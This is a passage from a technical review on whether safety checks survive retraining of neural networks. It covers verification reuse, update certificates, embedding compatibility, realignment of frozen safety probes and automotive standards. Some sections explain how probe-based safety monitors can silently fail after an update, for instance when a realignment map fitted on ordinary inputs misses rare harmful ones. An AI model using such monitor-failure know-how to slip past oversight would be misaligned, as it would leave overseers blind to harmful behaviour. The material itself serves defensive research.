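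*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that saves the combinations of active and inactive units it has ruled out. A combination that is impossible for one range of inputs is also impossible for any range within it, so later queries can skip it. This made verification 1.9 times as fast when the tool repeatedly divided the input range, and 1.35 times as fast when it searched for the largest change to an image that leaves its label the same.

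These conflicts are unsafe to keep after retraining, whereas an outdated search tree can only waste time. In the old two-unit network, the units can never both be positive. But a retrained network with hidden units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) can match the old one on all its training data, and the input (3, 1) makes both its units positive. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip real inputs and might accept a false claim.

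### Bounding the difference between two networks

Engineers can also try to prove that the new network stays close to the old one. Differential verification, which Paulsen and colleagues introduced in 2020, computes bounds on the difference between the two networks at every layer. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the readout of the two-unit network, from 2h₁ + h₂ to 2.1h₁ + h₂. Bounding each network separately puts the old output between 0 and 6 and the new one between 0 and 6.2, which allows a difference of up to 6.2. Subtracting the old formula from the new one first leaves only 0.1h₁, which is at most 0.2. Since the old output never exceeds 4, the new one never exceeds 4.2 and still satisfies y ≤ 6.

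Teuber and colleagues built a tool, VeryDiff, that tracks a zonotope for each of two networks' values and a third for the difference between them, layer by layer. It can prove ε-equivalence, meaning that the networks' outputs differ by less than ε for every input in a given set. In eight of nine comparisons with other tools, the median speedup on this task was more than tenfold. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff was typically over 300 times as fast as a leading general-purpose verifier.

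Differential verification did not help with Top-1 equivalence, which requires both networks to choose the same label. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation is fundamental. A tiny difference in scores can change the label wherever two classes nearly tie, so a tight bound on the difference does not prove that the labels match. They propose a version of equivalence that accounts for the classifier's confidence, and VeryDiff could prove this version over much larger regions of inputs.

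The method works best when the two networks have similar weights in the same positions. For the swapped and rescaled two-unit network, the output difference is

y − y′ = 2(h₁ − h₁′) + (h₂ − h₂′) + (5/3)h₁′ − 3h₂′.

Here h₁ − h₁′ ranges from −6 to 2 and h₂ − h₂′ from −1 to 2. Plain interval arithmetic then gives a range of −16 to 16 for the output difference, although the true difference is always zero. Bounding the two outputs separately would have given a tighter range, −6 to 6. If engineers first undo the swap and the rescaling, the weights are identical and the bound is zero.

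### Limits on the size of an update

Fine-tuners may be unwilling to share the new weights with an auditor. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) describes certificates that prove a limit on the change without revealing the weights. The certificates can limit the difference between the new and old weight matrices by its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), its rank, or its number of nonzero entries.

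To prove that the rank of Δ is at most r, the fine-tuner encodes Δ as a polynomial in two variables and commits to r pairs of one-variable polynomials whose products should add up to it. The auditor checks that the polynomial and the sum of products agree at a random point. If the rank of Δ is higher than r, they are different polynomials, which almost never agree at a random point. In a test on GPT-2 with a rank-8 LoRA, all the certificates took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. The auditor's check accepted the attention matrices with a rank limit of 8 and rejected them with a limit of 4. The prototype simulated part of the cryptography.

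The norm certificate is less convincing. The fine-tuner adds up the entries of Δ 40 times, with random signs each time, and the auditor accepts the update if no total exceeds a threshold. Shang and colleagues report that this caught 99.6 per cent of updates whose norm was 1.5 times the limit ε. But with their settings, the paper's threshold works out at 4.4ε, while the totals for such an update would typically be around 1.5ε, so the test should catch only about one in eight.

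Even a sound certificate limits only how the weights change, not how the model behaves, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge. Changing the two-unit readout from 2h₁ + h₂ to 200h₁ + h₂ alters one weight, so the change has rank 1 and meets any useful limit on rank or sparsity. Yet it raises the output for (3, 1) from 4 to 400.

A norm limit does restrict behaviour if we know how sensitive the output is to the weights. If a weight change of norm ε can move the output by at most Lε, then an old proof with more slack than Lε survives. Ugare and colleagues prove a result of this kind for updates to the last layer alone. The old search tree still works if the norm of the change is at most

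slack / (‖C‖ · η),

where C holds the coefficients of the property and η is the greatest length of a vector entering the last layer. In the two-unit network, the slack is 6 − 4 = 2, ‖C‖ is 1 and η is 2, so any change to the readout with a norm of at most 1 is safe.

For larger changes, the norm alone is a poor guide to whether the property still holds. Raising the first readout weight from 2 to 3.5, a change of norm 1.5, lets the output reach 7, which breaks the property. The swapped and rescaled network is at a distance of about 6.9 from the old one, measured over all its weights, but it computes the same function.

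In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit from the required behaviour. They look for a region around the current weights in which every network meets a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an old task. Developers can then train however they like and move the trained weights to the nearest point in the region. For the two-unit network with its first layer fixed, the region for y ≤ 6 contains every readout whose weights are both at most 3. The second weight could rise from 1 to 3, but the first could not rise to 3.5.

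Finding the largest such region is intractable for real networks, so the method searches among boxes and zonotopes. In tests that included image classification and hate-speech detection, it prevented forgetting at least as well as the usual techniques, which offer no guarantee. The guarantee covers average performance rather than every individual input, as a layer-by-layer proof would, and it holds only with high probability because the average is estimated from a finite sample.

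A requirement on the outputs also does not protect a probe that reads a hidden layer. To protect the probe, developers would have to include the values at the interface in the requirement.

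## Can the new model be made compatible with the old interface?

To keep an old reader working after retraining, developers can either constrain training so that the new network produces vectors the reader already handles correctly, or train the network freely and translate its vectors afterwards. Constraining training usually makes the new network somewhat less accurate. Translation doesn't change the new network, but it adds a fitted map between the network and the reader, and that map can be wrong.

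### Training the new model to suit the old reader

Much of the work on constrained training comes from image search, for example in databases of faces. If engineers replace the model that computed the stored vectors, new query vectors no longer match them, so the engineers have to run the new model on every stored photograph, a process called backfilling. *FastFill* (Jaeckle, Faghri and colleagues, 2023) reports that backfilling can take months in large systems and that its cost often stops engineers from adopting a better model.

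In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the new model so that its query vectors would work with the old database. Their strict definition of compatibility, in effect an interface contract, compares the new vector of one photograph with the old vector of another. The two must be at least as close as the two old vectors were if the photographs show the same person, and at least as far apart if they show different people. Checking every pair in a large database is impractical, so they adopted a weaker test that requires new queries to perform better on the old database than old queries did. Because this test measures average performance, a model can pass it and still fail to find some people whom the old model found.

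Their method reuses the classifier from the old model's training. That classifier holds one weight vector for each person in the training data, and training moves a person's photographs towards that person's weight vector. Backward-compatible training freezes the old classifier and adds a second term to the new model's loss:

L = L(new classifier, new vectors) + λ · L(old classifier, new vectors).

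The second term is small only if the old classifier can recognise people from the new vectors. Minimising it therefore pulls the new vectors towards the old classifier's weight vectors, where the stored vectors already are. The constant λ sets the strength of the pull.

Shen and colleagues trained an old model on half the people in a collection of 1.7 million celebrity photographs, and new models on all the people. They searched a separate set of faces, using a threshold that gave a false match in 1 per cent of searches for strangers. The table shows the percentage of known people that the system identified.

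| Model for the query | Model for the database | Identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0.0% |
| New, penalty on distance from old vectors | Old | 0.5% |
| New, backward-compatible | Old | 67.2% |
| New, backward-compatible | Same new model | 73.9% |
| New, trained independently | Same new model | 76.9% |

The last two rows show that compatibility lowered accuracy by 3.0 percentage points. On a second task, deciding whether two sets of photographs show the same person, accuracy fell from 87.0 to 85.4 per cent. The old classifier has no weight vectors for people who appear only in the new data. When Shen and colleagues used the average of each person's old vectors instead, the system identified 70.7 per cent of people in the old database, and the loss shrank to 2.5 points.

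The penalty in the third row pulled each photograph's new vector towards its own old vector, which may have been too restrictive. Compatibility also failed when the two models had different geometries. Adding a ReLU after the new model's output to rule out negative entries reduced identification in the old database to 17.7 per cent. Changing from an ordinary softmax classifier to one that enforces a margin between people also left the new model worse than the old one.

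Successive updates worked better. Shen and colleagues trained a second model to be compatible with the first, and a third to be compatible only with the second. The third model still identified 36.1 per cent of people in the first model's database, compared with 39.0 per cent for the second model and 22.6 per cent for the first.

### Translating the stored vectors

In *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems* (2021), Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues argued that making new vectors match old ones works against the purpose of an update, which is to learn better features. They trained the new model without this constraint and translated the stored vectors instead. A small network, trained on images that both models have processed, learns to predict an image's new vector from its old one.

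The old vector may lack information that the new model needs. If the old model was trained only to tell red objects from blue ones, its vectors may contain nothing about shape, and no map from old vectors to new ones can recover it. Forward-compatible training therefore prepares for the next update by storing a second vector, called side-information, when an image first enters the database. This vector comes from a network trained to capture features that the current task might not use. The best such network learned from unlabeled images.

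In the main experiment, the old model learned 500 classes of ImageNet pictures and the new one learned 1,000. With a fully backfilled database, the new model's closest match had the right class 68.1 per cent of the time. Backward-compatible training reduced that to 62.4 per cent, and queries from the model trained this way scored 46.9 per cent on the old database, barely above the old model's 46.5. With translated vectors, the unconstrained new model scored 65.0 per cent, which was 18.1 points higher than the backward-compatible model's score on the old database. The same gap was 5.4 points for pictures of places and 8.3 for faces.

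Most of the gain on ImageNet came from the map, which reached 61.8 per cent without side-information. Side-information mattered more over two successive updates, where it raised accuracy from 44.9 to 57.4 per cent. Mapping straight from the first model to the third gave 59.9 per cent, so chaining maps adds some error. The comparison with backward-compatible training is uneven, because this method has to translate every vector in the database and backward-compatible training changes none of them. But translating a vector of 128 numbers takes far less computation than processing an image again.

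The translation puts the database in the new model's coordinates. Nearest-neighbour search works as long as queries and stored vectors share the same coordinates. But Ramanujan and colleagues' method doesn't preserve the interface for probes or modules trained on the old vectors, and they acknowledge that these still have to change.

*FastFill* combined a map of this kind, without side-information, with gradual backfilling. Jaeckle and colleagues found that recomputing vectors in random order could make searches worse before improving them. They trained a second network to predict the map's error on each stored vector, and recomputed the vectors with the highest predicted error first.

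By 2026, many search systems used embedding models that their operators could not retrain, because a supplier served them through an API or had trained them at great expense. *PoTAS* (Byun, Chang and Moon, 2026) describes the usual approach, which is to freeze both models and train a small adapter that maps new query vectors into the old space. The system can then search the old database immediately and gradually re-embed its contents with the new model.

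During that period the database contains both kinds of vector, and the system has to merge two lists of results by similarity scores that may not be comparable. In one upgrade that Byun and colleagues tested, the new model's best score was higher than the old model's for every query, so the system returned only backfilled items. With plain merging, accuracy dropped sharply as soon as backfilling began, and on average it stayed below the old model's until at least 70 per cent of the database had been backfilled.

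The remedy rescales the new scores so that the highest scores from each part of the database have a similar mean and spread, and it trains the adapter further on the wrong answers that score highest. Averaged over the whole migration and four upgrades, the share of queries with a correct first result rose from between 0.56 and 0.62, depending on the adapter, to about 0.72. On average, the system now beat the old model from the start of the migration. The adapters had made the two spaces searchable together, but the scores still needed separate calibration. Similarly, a monitor can still rank inputs correctly after a model update but need a new threshold.

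### Keeping chosen content readable

A safety monitor needs less than a search engine, since only a few properties have to stay readable. Dingeto calls the extra training objective mentioned earlier RECAP, which stands for "Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors". Small linear classifiers, or heads, read a chosen layer and predict known facts about the input while the network trains. The loss is

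L = L_LM(θ) + w · L_heads(h(θ), y),

where θ is the network's weights, L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, h(θ) is the hidden vector, y is the known facts, and w sets how much the heads count. The gradient from the heads also changes θ, so the network learns to keep those facts in a form that a linear classifier can read.

In small synthetic models, this raised the language-modelling loss by 0.001 nats. In Pythia-160M, keeping 64 common words readable raised the loss by 0.010 nats, or 1 per cent in perplexity, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (−0.015 to 0.034) that includes zero. For 512 words, the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 15 to 22 per cent in perplexity. The layer has only 768 coordinates, so 512 targets take up much of its capacity.

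A low loss on the heads does not reliably show that the method worked. In a first attempt with 512 words, the heads achieved a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, which is nearly always right for rare words. The failure showed up only when new, independent probes found no additional information. Giving the rare positive cases more weight fixed it.

The added readability fades quickly without the heads, so they have to stay in use, but not constantly. When Dingeto applied the heads' loss every tenth step, probes for two groups of words still had AUCs of 0.85 and 0.90 after 2,000 steps, compared with 0.79 and 0.81 without the heads.

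In backward-compatible training, Shen and colleagues freeze the old reader, so the new vectors have to work with it. In RECAP, Dingeto trains the heads along with the network, so the content stays readable but the direction that represents it can move. An old probe might therefore fail, although a new or realigned one would work. RECAP also helps only with the chosen content. For 64 other words, probes did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one.

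Readable content may also have little effect on the network's behaviour. When Dingeto altered the hidden vector at that layer, the model's behaviour barely changed. A monitor could therefore reliably read a fact from a copy that later layers mostly don't use, which would be a weakness if the monitor is meant to detect what the network is about to do.

### Mapping new vectors back to old ones

Realignment needs no change to training. Engineers run the same inputs through the old and new networks, which gives pairs of vectors (zᵢ, zᵢ′), old and new. They then look for a matrix W and a shift c that minimise

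Σ ‖Wzᵢ′ + c − zᵢ‖².

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = z̄ − Wz̄′, where the bars denote averages. If we substitute this back and set the derivative with respect to W to zero, we get

W = CK⁻¹,

where K is the covariance matrix of the new vectors and C is the covariance between the old and new ones. The inputs need no labels, because the old vector is the target.

For the two-unit network, two inputs are enough to determine W, and no shift is needed. The input (3, 1) has the old vector (2, 0) and the new vector (0, 1). The input (1, 3) has the old vector (0, 2) and the new vector (6, 0). W must therefore map (0, 1) to (2, 0) and (6, 0) to (0, 2), so its rows are (0, 2) and (1/3, 0). This is the inverse of the matrix M that retraining applied. After W is applied, the old readout gives the correct outputs for the two inputs, 4 and 2.

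W doubles one coordinate and divides the other by three, so it is not a rotation. The best map that only rotates or reflects would swap the two units without rescaling them, so the old readout would give 2 instead of 4 for the first input and 6 instead of 2 for the second.

Dingeto found something similar in small language models. Affine maps fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the old probes' accuracy in all nine cases. Dingeto then tried restricted maps on three of these cases, two between models with different seeds and one between checkpoints of the same model. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it required also stretching or shearing the space in 16 to 64 directions.

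Duan tested realignment on frozen safety monitors, fitting one map for each combination of model, update and layer on unlabelled prompts separate from the test prompts. The old probes then scored the mapped vectors. Of 216 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe, 111 had degraded enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of them. Random rotations and maps fitted on wrongly paired activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on the true pairing.

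Duan counted a monitor as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUC or ended above 0.70, which is lenient. The averages are more convincing. The privacy monitor's AUC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and after realignment it was 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. The harmful-request monitor's AUC recovered to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. But Duan tested only two models, and AUC does not show whether the old threshold still works.

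The old threshold may flag fewer prompts after realignment, because a least-squares map's predictions of the old scores vary less than the scores themselves. If the map explains 90 per cent of the variance in harmless prompts' scores, the realigned scores have only 95 per cent of the old standard deviation. With normally distributed scores, a threshold that used to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts would flag about 0.7 per cent, and it would probably miss more harmful ones as well. Engineers can correct this by using harmless prompts to reset the threshold.

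A map can only use information that the new vectors still contain. In another of Dingeto's experiments, a training objective that pulled each hidden vector towards its own reconstruction removed information from the network. Newly trained probes could not recover it either, so realignment was impossible.

### Describing inputs by their neighbours

Relative representations avoid fitting a map. Moschella and colleagues choose a fixed set of inputs called anchors, run them through the network, and describe every other input by its similarity to each anchor:

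r(x) = (sim(z, a₁), sim(z, a₂), …, sim(z, a_k)),

where z is the vector for x and a₁ to a_k are the vectors for the anchors. After retraining, engineers run the anchors through the new network and compute the similarities again. A reader trained on r rather than z can then work with either network, as long as the similarities stay the same.

They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This cosine stays the same if retraining rotates or reflects the space or multiplies every vector by the same number. It changes if retraining shifts all the vectors, although many networks already centre their vectors to some degree, and it can change if retraining stretches one coordinate more than another. For example, (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71. The matrix M turns them into (3, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), whose cosine is 0.16.

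In the two-unit network, this stretching does not change the cosines. The two units are never active together, so every hidden vector lies along one axis or the other, and its cosine with each anchor is 1 or 0 both before and after retraining. But a measure that ignores changes of scale also discards whatever the network represents by length. For example, the inputs (3, 1) and (2, 1) have the old hidden vectors (2, 0) and (1, 0). These vectors have the same cosines with the anchors, but the correct outputs are 4 and 2, so the cosines alone are not enough to compute the output.

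Moschella and colleagues tested the method on two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different text. They used 300 words as anchors and compared about 20,000 others. In the original coordinates, a word's vector in one set was essentially never close to its vector in the other. In relative form, the closest match to a word was usually the same word. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, where 1 would mean that the same word always ranked first. But the average cosine between a word's two relative vectors was only 0.86, and the lists of ten nearest neighbours overlapped by less than 40 per cent. The relative vectors are therefore similar enough to find equivalent words, but a reader with a precise threshold might still give different answers.

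Readers have to use relative vectors from the start, so this method protects future interfaces but doesn't rescue an old probe trained on z.

### Replacing a model that sends vectors

Systems in which language models exchange latent vectors directly test whether a new model can work with an old interface, because an operator may want to replace one model and keep the others. *LatBridge* reports a pilot study using Interlat, an existing method that trains a connection for one particular sender and receiver. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one receiver scored 12.0 per cent with its original sender, 0.67 per cent after the researchers replaced the sender but kept the connection, and 0.5 per cent with no communication. Across the two receivers tested, only 1.5 to 10 per cent of the benefit of communication remained on MATH, and none remained on ALFWorld, where models choose actions in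 a simulated household.

The proposed solution puts a third, frozen language model, the Bridge, between the sender and the receiver and trains a separate mapping on each side. Replacing the sender then requires a new mapping only on the sender's side. Across eight combinations of small models, accuracy averaged 14.8 per cent on MATH and 27.3 per cent on ALFWorld. Every combination worked to some extent, so the mapping on the unchanged side was reusable.

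The faster version of the system scored even higher, at 18.0 and 36.6 per cent, but this is not evidence for reuse. It builds the receiver's input directly from a task prompt without using the sender, so its scores are the same whichever model is the sender. That it scored higher without a sender suggests that the tasks are a weak test of what a sender contributes. The reusable mappings also depend on the Bridge staying fixed. If developers update it, they may have to retrain both sides, so the approach still needs a fixed interface, which is now the Bridge.

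Marincat (2026), in *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects*, studied messages whose exact meaning was known. Each group of four agents shared one small frozen language model and one trained adapter. The agents carried out a calculation with the numbers 0 to 16, and each passed the running result to the next as two 896-dimensional vectors. Within each of six groups, replacing a message with another that carried the same number did not affect the answer. Marincat then inserted messages from each group into each of the other five, for a total of 30 combinations.

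The groups had learned the same meanings but usually represented them with different vectors. Two groups with the same starting weights and different data orders could exchange messages perfectly in both directions. A second such pair succeeded only partly, with accuracy as low as 75 per cent under some conditions. None of the 26 directions between groups with different starting weights worked without translation. Two pairs with shared starting weights are limited evidence, but the results fit the general pattern that representations stay more similar when training starts from the same weights.

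An old interface can also hinder new learning. Marincat trained a group whose messages had no consistent meaning from one calculation to the next on new operations. The group reached 17 per cent accuracy when it kept its old communication weights and could adjust them, and 86 per cent with the same amount of training when Marincat reset only those weights. This was only one group, and its interface was unusually poor. In two groups with consistent messages, keeping the old interface made little difference, and it never raised accuracy by the 10 points Marincat had set as the threshold for a large benefit. Developers therefore can't assume that preserving an interface will make the next round of training easier.

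### Rare inputs

The main objection to realignment is that engineers fit the map mostly on ordinary inputs, while a safety check is meant for rare ones. In the two-unit network, for example, suppose that x₁ is larger than x₂ in every input used to fit the map. The first coordinate of the new vector is then always zero, so the data don't determine where W should send it. Many maps fit equally well, and a standard choice is the one with the smallest entries, whose rows are (0, 2) and (0, 0).

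This map reproduces every old vector in the fitting data exactly. But for the input (1, 3), it turns the new vector (6, 0) into (0, 0) instead of (0, 2). A probe that should raise an alert when h₂ exceeds 1 would never raise one, and a check on ordinary data would show no error.

A few rare examples may not be enough to prevent this. Engineers often add a penalty, λ‖W‖², to stop the map from fitting noise. In this network, the penalty multiplies the entry that should be 1/3 by S/(S + λ), where S is the sum of the squared values of the first new coordinate over the fitting data. If that coordinate is active so rarely that S is only equal to λ, the penalty halves the entry. The input (1, 3) then gives h₂ = 1, which is just too low to trigger the probe.

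Marincat's experiment tested this by fitting maps between groups on messages carrying nine of the 17 numbers, then applying them to the other eight. Rotations had a mean accuracy of 0.998 on the nine numbers, even at points in the calculation not used for fitting, but only 0.36 on the other eight. More flexible maps did worse on those eight, with a mean accuracy of 0.20 for linear maps and 0.10 for a small neural network, because they had more freedom to fit the nine numbers without learning anything general.

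That test was hard because nine meanings can't determine a map between spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Fitting an affine map between vectors of 4,096 numbers requires at least 4,097 inputs that vary in every direction, and in practice many more. Dingeto's maps were fitted to about 7,000 pairs and worked. Rotation was too restrictive in Dingeto's experiment but worked best in Marincat's, so the right kind of map seems to depend on how varied the fitting data are.

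Search systems have a milder version of this problem. Byun and colleagues found that matching the whole distribution of scores from the old and new parts of a database gave a lower average accuracy (0.644) than matching only the highest scores (0.685). A good fit to most scores does not guarantee a good fit at the extremes, which determine the results of both a search and a monitor with a strict threshold.

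Duan's privacy monitor, however, recovered almost fully after realignment, even though Duan suspected that personal details occupy directions with little variance, where a map should be weakest. So a map can preserve a small signal if the fitting prompts vary along the signal's direction. But about half of Duan's test prompts contained the property being monitored, and they came from the same datasets as the monitors' training examples, so the results don't show how realignment would handle a new kind of attack.

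Engineers can reduce the risk through their choice of inputs. The pairs need no labels, so adding known attacks, unusual languages or simulated accidents only means running both models on them. This requires keeping the old model, or at least its stored vectors and the inputs that produced them. To test the map, engineers can leave out an entire kind of input at a time, as Marincat did with numbers, instead of a random sample, which would mostly resemble the inputs used to fit the map.

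The test should also measure how much the mapping error changes the old probe's score. If the mapped vector for some input differs from the old one by e = Wz′ + c − z, the score changes by w·e, whose magnitude is at most ‖w‖·‖e‖. Any input whose old score was further than that from the threshold keeps its verdict. The average size of e over all inputs is a poor guide to the change in score, because only the part of e along w affects it. Engineers can compare the old and realigned scores directly for each kind of input, again without labels.

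This comparison shows that the repaired monitor agrees with the old one, including where the old one was wrong. Engineers need labelled examples to check whether it still catches harmful prompts at an acceptable rate. With enough of those examples, they could train a new probe instead of repairing the old one. Realignment is most useful when labels are scarce, because engineers can fit the map on unlabelled data and keep the labelled examples for testing.

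For a formal proof, engineers treat the map as one more layer and use the verification tool to show that Wg′(x) + c lies in the old set S for every permitted input x. This check can't show that each region of S still represents the same situation, so they again have to test that with examples.

Where examples are lacking, a system could try to recognise inputs on which its map is unreliable. Jaeckle and colleagues trained a network to predict the map's errors, and it ranked images in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.67 with the true errors. A monitor could use these predictions to send doubtful inputs to a slower check. But the predictor learns from the same kind of data as the map, so it may also be wrong about inputs unlike any it has seen.

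## Can a learned part be certified as a separate component?

A carmaker can buy brakes and a camera system from different suppliers, approve each against its own specification, and then test them together. If the camera supplier later changes its software, the brakes stay approved. A learned part can be approved separately like this only if it has a boundary that retraining leaves in place and the values crossing that boundary keep their meaning.

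### The units that ISO 26262 relies on

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for preventing dangerous malfunctions in car electronics and software. Engineers start from hazards, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, and derive safety requirements for the system, then for its software, and finally for individual software units. They then test from the units up to the whole system. Each hazard gets an integrity level from A to D, and level D requires the most rigorous methods.

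When Salay and colleagues analysed the standard in 2017, they concluded that it depends on a stable hierarchy of components. Assessors understand a complex system more easily in pieces, and compositional proofs need pieces too. A network trained end to end, from camera images to steering commands, has layers, but the layers are only a general-purpose structure that training fills with functions. An engineer might find a group of units that detects lane markings, but after retraining on slightly different data the group may have moved or disappeared. A unit test needs a fixed object, and here there is none. (Later evidence suggests that the structure changes less under light fine-tuning than under training from scratch.)

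Training can end in many different solutions, which may differ greatly in structure even if the networks behave alike. Salay and colleagues therefore warned that parts of earlier safety assessments are hard to reuse after retraining, even when the training data stay the same.

They recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside individual components, with programmed code connecting them. Even under this rule, a single learned component can be so large that it is effectively an end-to-end system. The standard calls for components of limited size whose contents belong together, but engineers have no easy way to judge the complexity of a neural network.

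Even with this restriction, much of the standard doesn't fit. Of its 75 software techniques, 34 apply to single units, and about 40 per cent of those have no meaning for a learned component. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes is an example. Techniques that treat the unit as a black box, such as testing at boundary values, work unchanged.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, distinguished two reasons for the poor fit: nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, and a network's weights aren't readable the way code is. They calculated what share of the recommended methods would still be usable if only one of these problems existed, counting highly recommended methods twice and averaging over the four integrity levels.

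| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

Verification here means checking a design against its specification, for example by inspection, and testing means running it. If engineers can specify what crosses a learned part's boundary, they keep nearly all the tests without understanding the inside (second row). A latent interface usually has neither a specification nor a readable implementation, so it is a poor place to put the boundary.

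A programmed planner shows what engineers give up when they replace code with a network. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. Its programmers had divided the work into 14 named scenes, such as following a lane or stopping in an emergency, and each scene into stages and tasks. The researchers extracted the 80 possible transitions between scenes from the code and built tests around those they could simulate. In 20,635 tests they found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 root causes. They patched four, and the problems those four had caused disappeared with no apparent side effects.

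The tests exercised 84 per cent of the planner's functions and 63 per cent of its decisions, so the team knew how much they had left untested. A learned planner has no comparable list of transitions for tests to cover. Its developers would usually correct a fault by retraining, which can change behaviour elsewhere.

### What the standards say now

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a specification for AI in cars. It extends ISO 26262 and a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements. Developers instead write an assurance argument for each project, which is a structured, evidence-backed case that the risk is acceptable.

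The specification includes a clause on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment. It also has an annex on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks, so the standards committee has considered the problem that Salay and colleagues raised. The annex is informative, which means it sets no requirements.

For a worked example, BSI, the British standards body, published Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The component receives video frames and outputs a box and a label for each traffic sign. Hawkins derives three requirements for stop signs from an analysis of the vehicle:

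- when a sign on the car's path is within 80 metres, the component must detect it in 95 per cent of frames,
- when there is no sign, it must avoid reporting one in more than 99 per cent of frames,
- it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins then combines these into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the component must reach across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to the sign. The score falls if the component misses signs, reports signs that aren't there or draws their bounding boxes inaccurately.

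All these requirements concern the detector's output. In the example, the developers start from the weights of a network built for an autonomous truck, train many candidate models, and choose among those that pass the tests. The candidates may well have incompatible internal representations, but this does not matter because the rest of the car receives only boxes and labels. Developers can later run the same tests on a retrained model, but its approval would not cover a monitor that reads one of the detector's hidden layers.

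However, a single score may not reveal a change, because two models that both score 0.90 can differ in how many signs they miss and how many they falsely detect. Hawkins requires developers to justify that meeting the threshold guarantees the three original requirements, and they would be wise to measure those requirements separately after retraining.

*Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) had already treated the whole network as one unit, and noted that some of ISO 26262's process requirements clearly could not apply to it. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, argued that safety work on a learned part has to begin earlier, when engineers define the vehicle function. They mapped that work onto the standard's required documents, but left out end-to-end driving.

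UL 4600, an American standard released in April 2020 for autonomous products, lists topics that a developer's safety case must address. It doesn't prescribe a technology or set passing scores, so a developer who follows it has to argue that a retrained part is still safe.

Certifiers still lack an agreed method. *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* (O'Brien, 2025), written by an engineer at the certification company exida, lists seven traditional techniques that do not directly apply to typical AI models. They include unit testing, module testing and testing at internal interfaces, which checks that information flows correctly between components. O'Brien adds that the industry has not agreed on how to meet ISO/PAS 8800, for example on how to demonstrate that a risk is low enough.

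O'Brien suggests checking, while cars are in operation, that new inputs fall into the expected regions of a network's embedding space. Because this check depends on a latent representation, engineers would have to test the regions again after retraining, and probably redraw them, even if the new network passed every output test.

More detailed rules are being prepared. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) is still the current edition of ISO 26262's software part. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) reported plans to adapt that part to machine learning in a third edition, due in 2027 at the earliest. Another part of the new edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), covers change management and calls for engineers to tailor the safety work to the change they have made. A twelve-week ballot on Part 8 opened on 14 October 2026.

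A week earlier, ISO had registered a project for the first part of a new ISO 8800 series. That part will define the series' vocabulary. The second part will set general requirements, which ISO intends later parts to refine for specific methods such as machine learning.

### Where driving systems keep explicit interfaces

Few current driving systems are either a programmed architecture or a single opaque network, the two extremes that Salay and colleagues contrast. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that developers train as a whole to optimise the final driving plan, but that keep recognisable internal structures. One influential example, UniAD, has parts for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, and the planning objective shapes all of them.

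Developers of self-driving cars moved away from separate modules partly because the interfaces between them lost information. A detector that outputs a list of objects can score well on its own benchmark and still omit things the planner needs, such as the texture of the road or a small obstacle that fits no category. Joint training uses the planner's errors to correct the earlier parts. But it also makes it harder to tell which part caused a failure, and the network may learn shortcuts, such as relying on the car's own motion and underusing the cameras.

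Guan and colleagues conclude that developers should ask where to put the interfaces that must stay stable for safety, debugging and evaluation. They distinguish auxiliary supervision from auxiliary interfaces. For example, a driving network may learn to mark the occupied areas of the road during training. If developers remove that output before deployment, it was only auxiliary supervision, which may have improved the representation but leaves engineers no output to check. If the output stays in the deployed car, it is an auxiliary interface that engineers can monitor, though it requires extra computation and calibration.

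Many systems also output a planned trajectory instead of steering commands. Engineers can check the trajectory for collisions, comfort and departures from the drivable area before a controller follows it. Retraining cannot change the physical meaning of the trajectory's coordinates, because that meaning is fixed by the controller and the road.

Waymo's system, described earlier, fits this pattern, because the company validates the car's decisions against explicit objects and road elements. The planner doesn't have to use these objects, since a separate checker can compare its plan with them. But if part of the network computes the objects from a latent representation, that part is another reader of the representation, and retraining can break it. The checker may then approve a dangerous plan because a pedestrian is missing from its list of objects.

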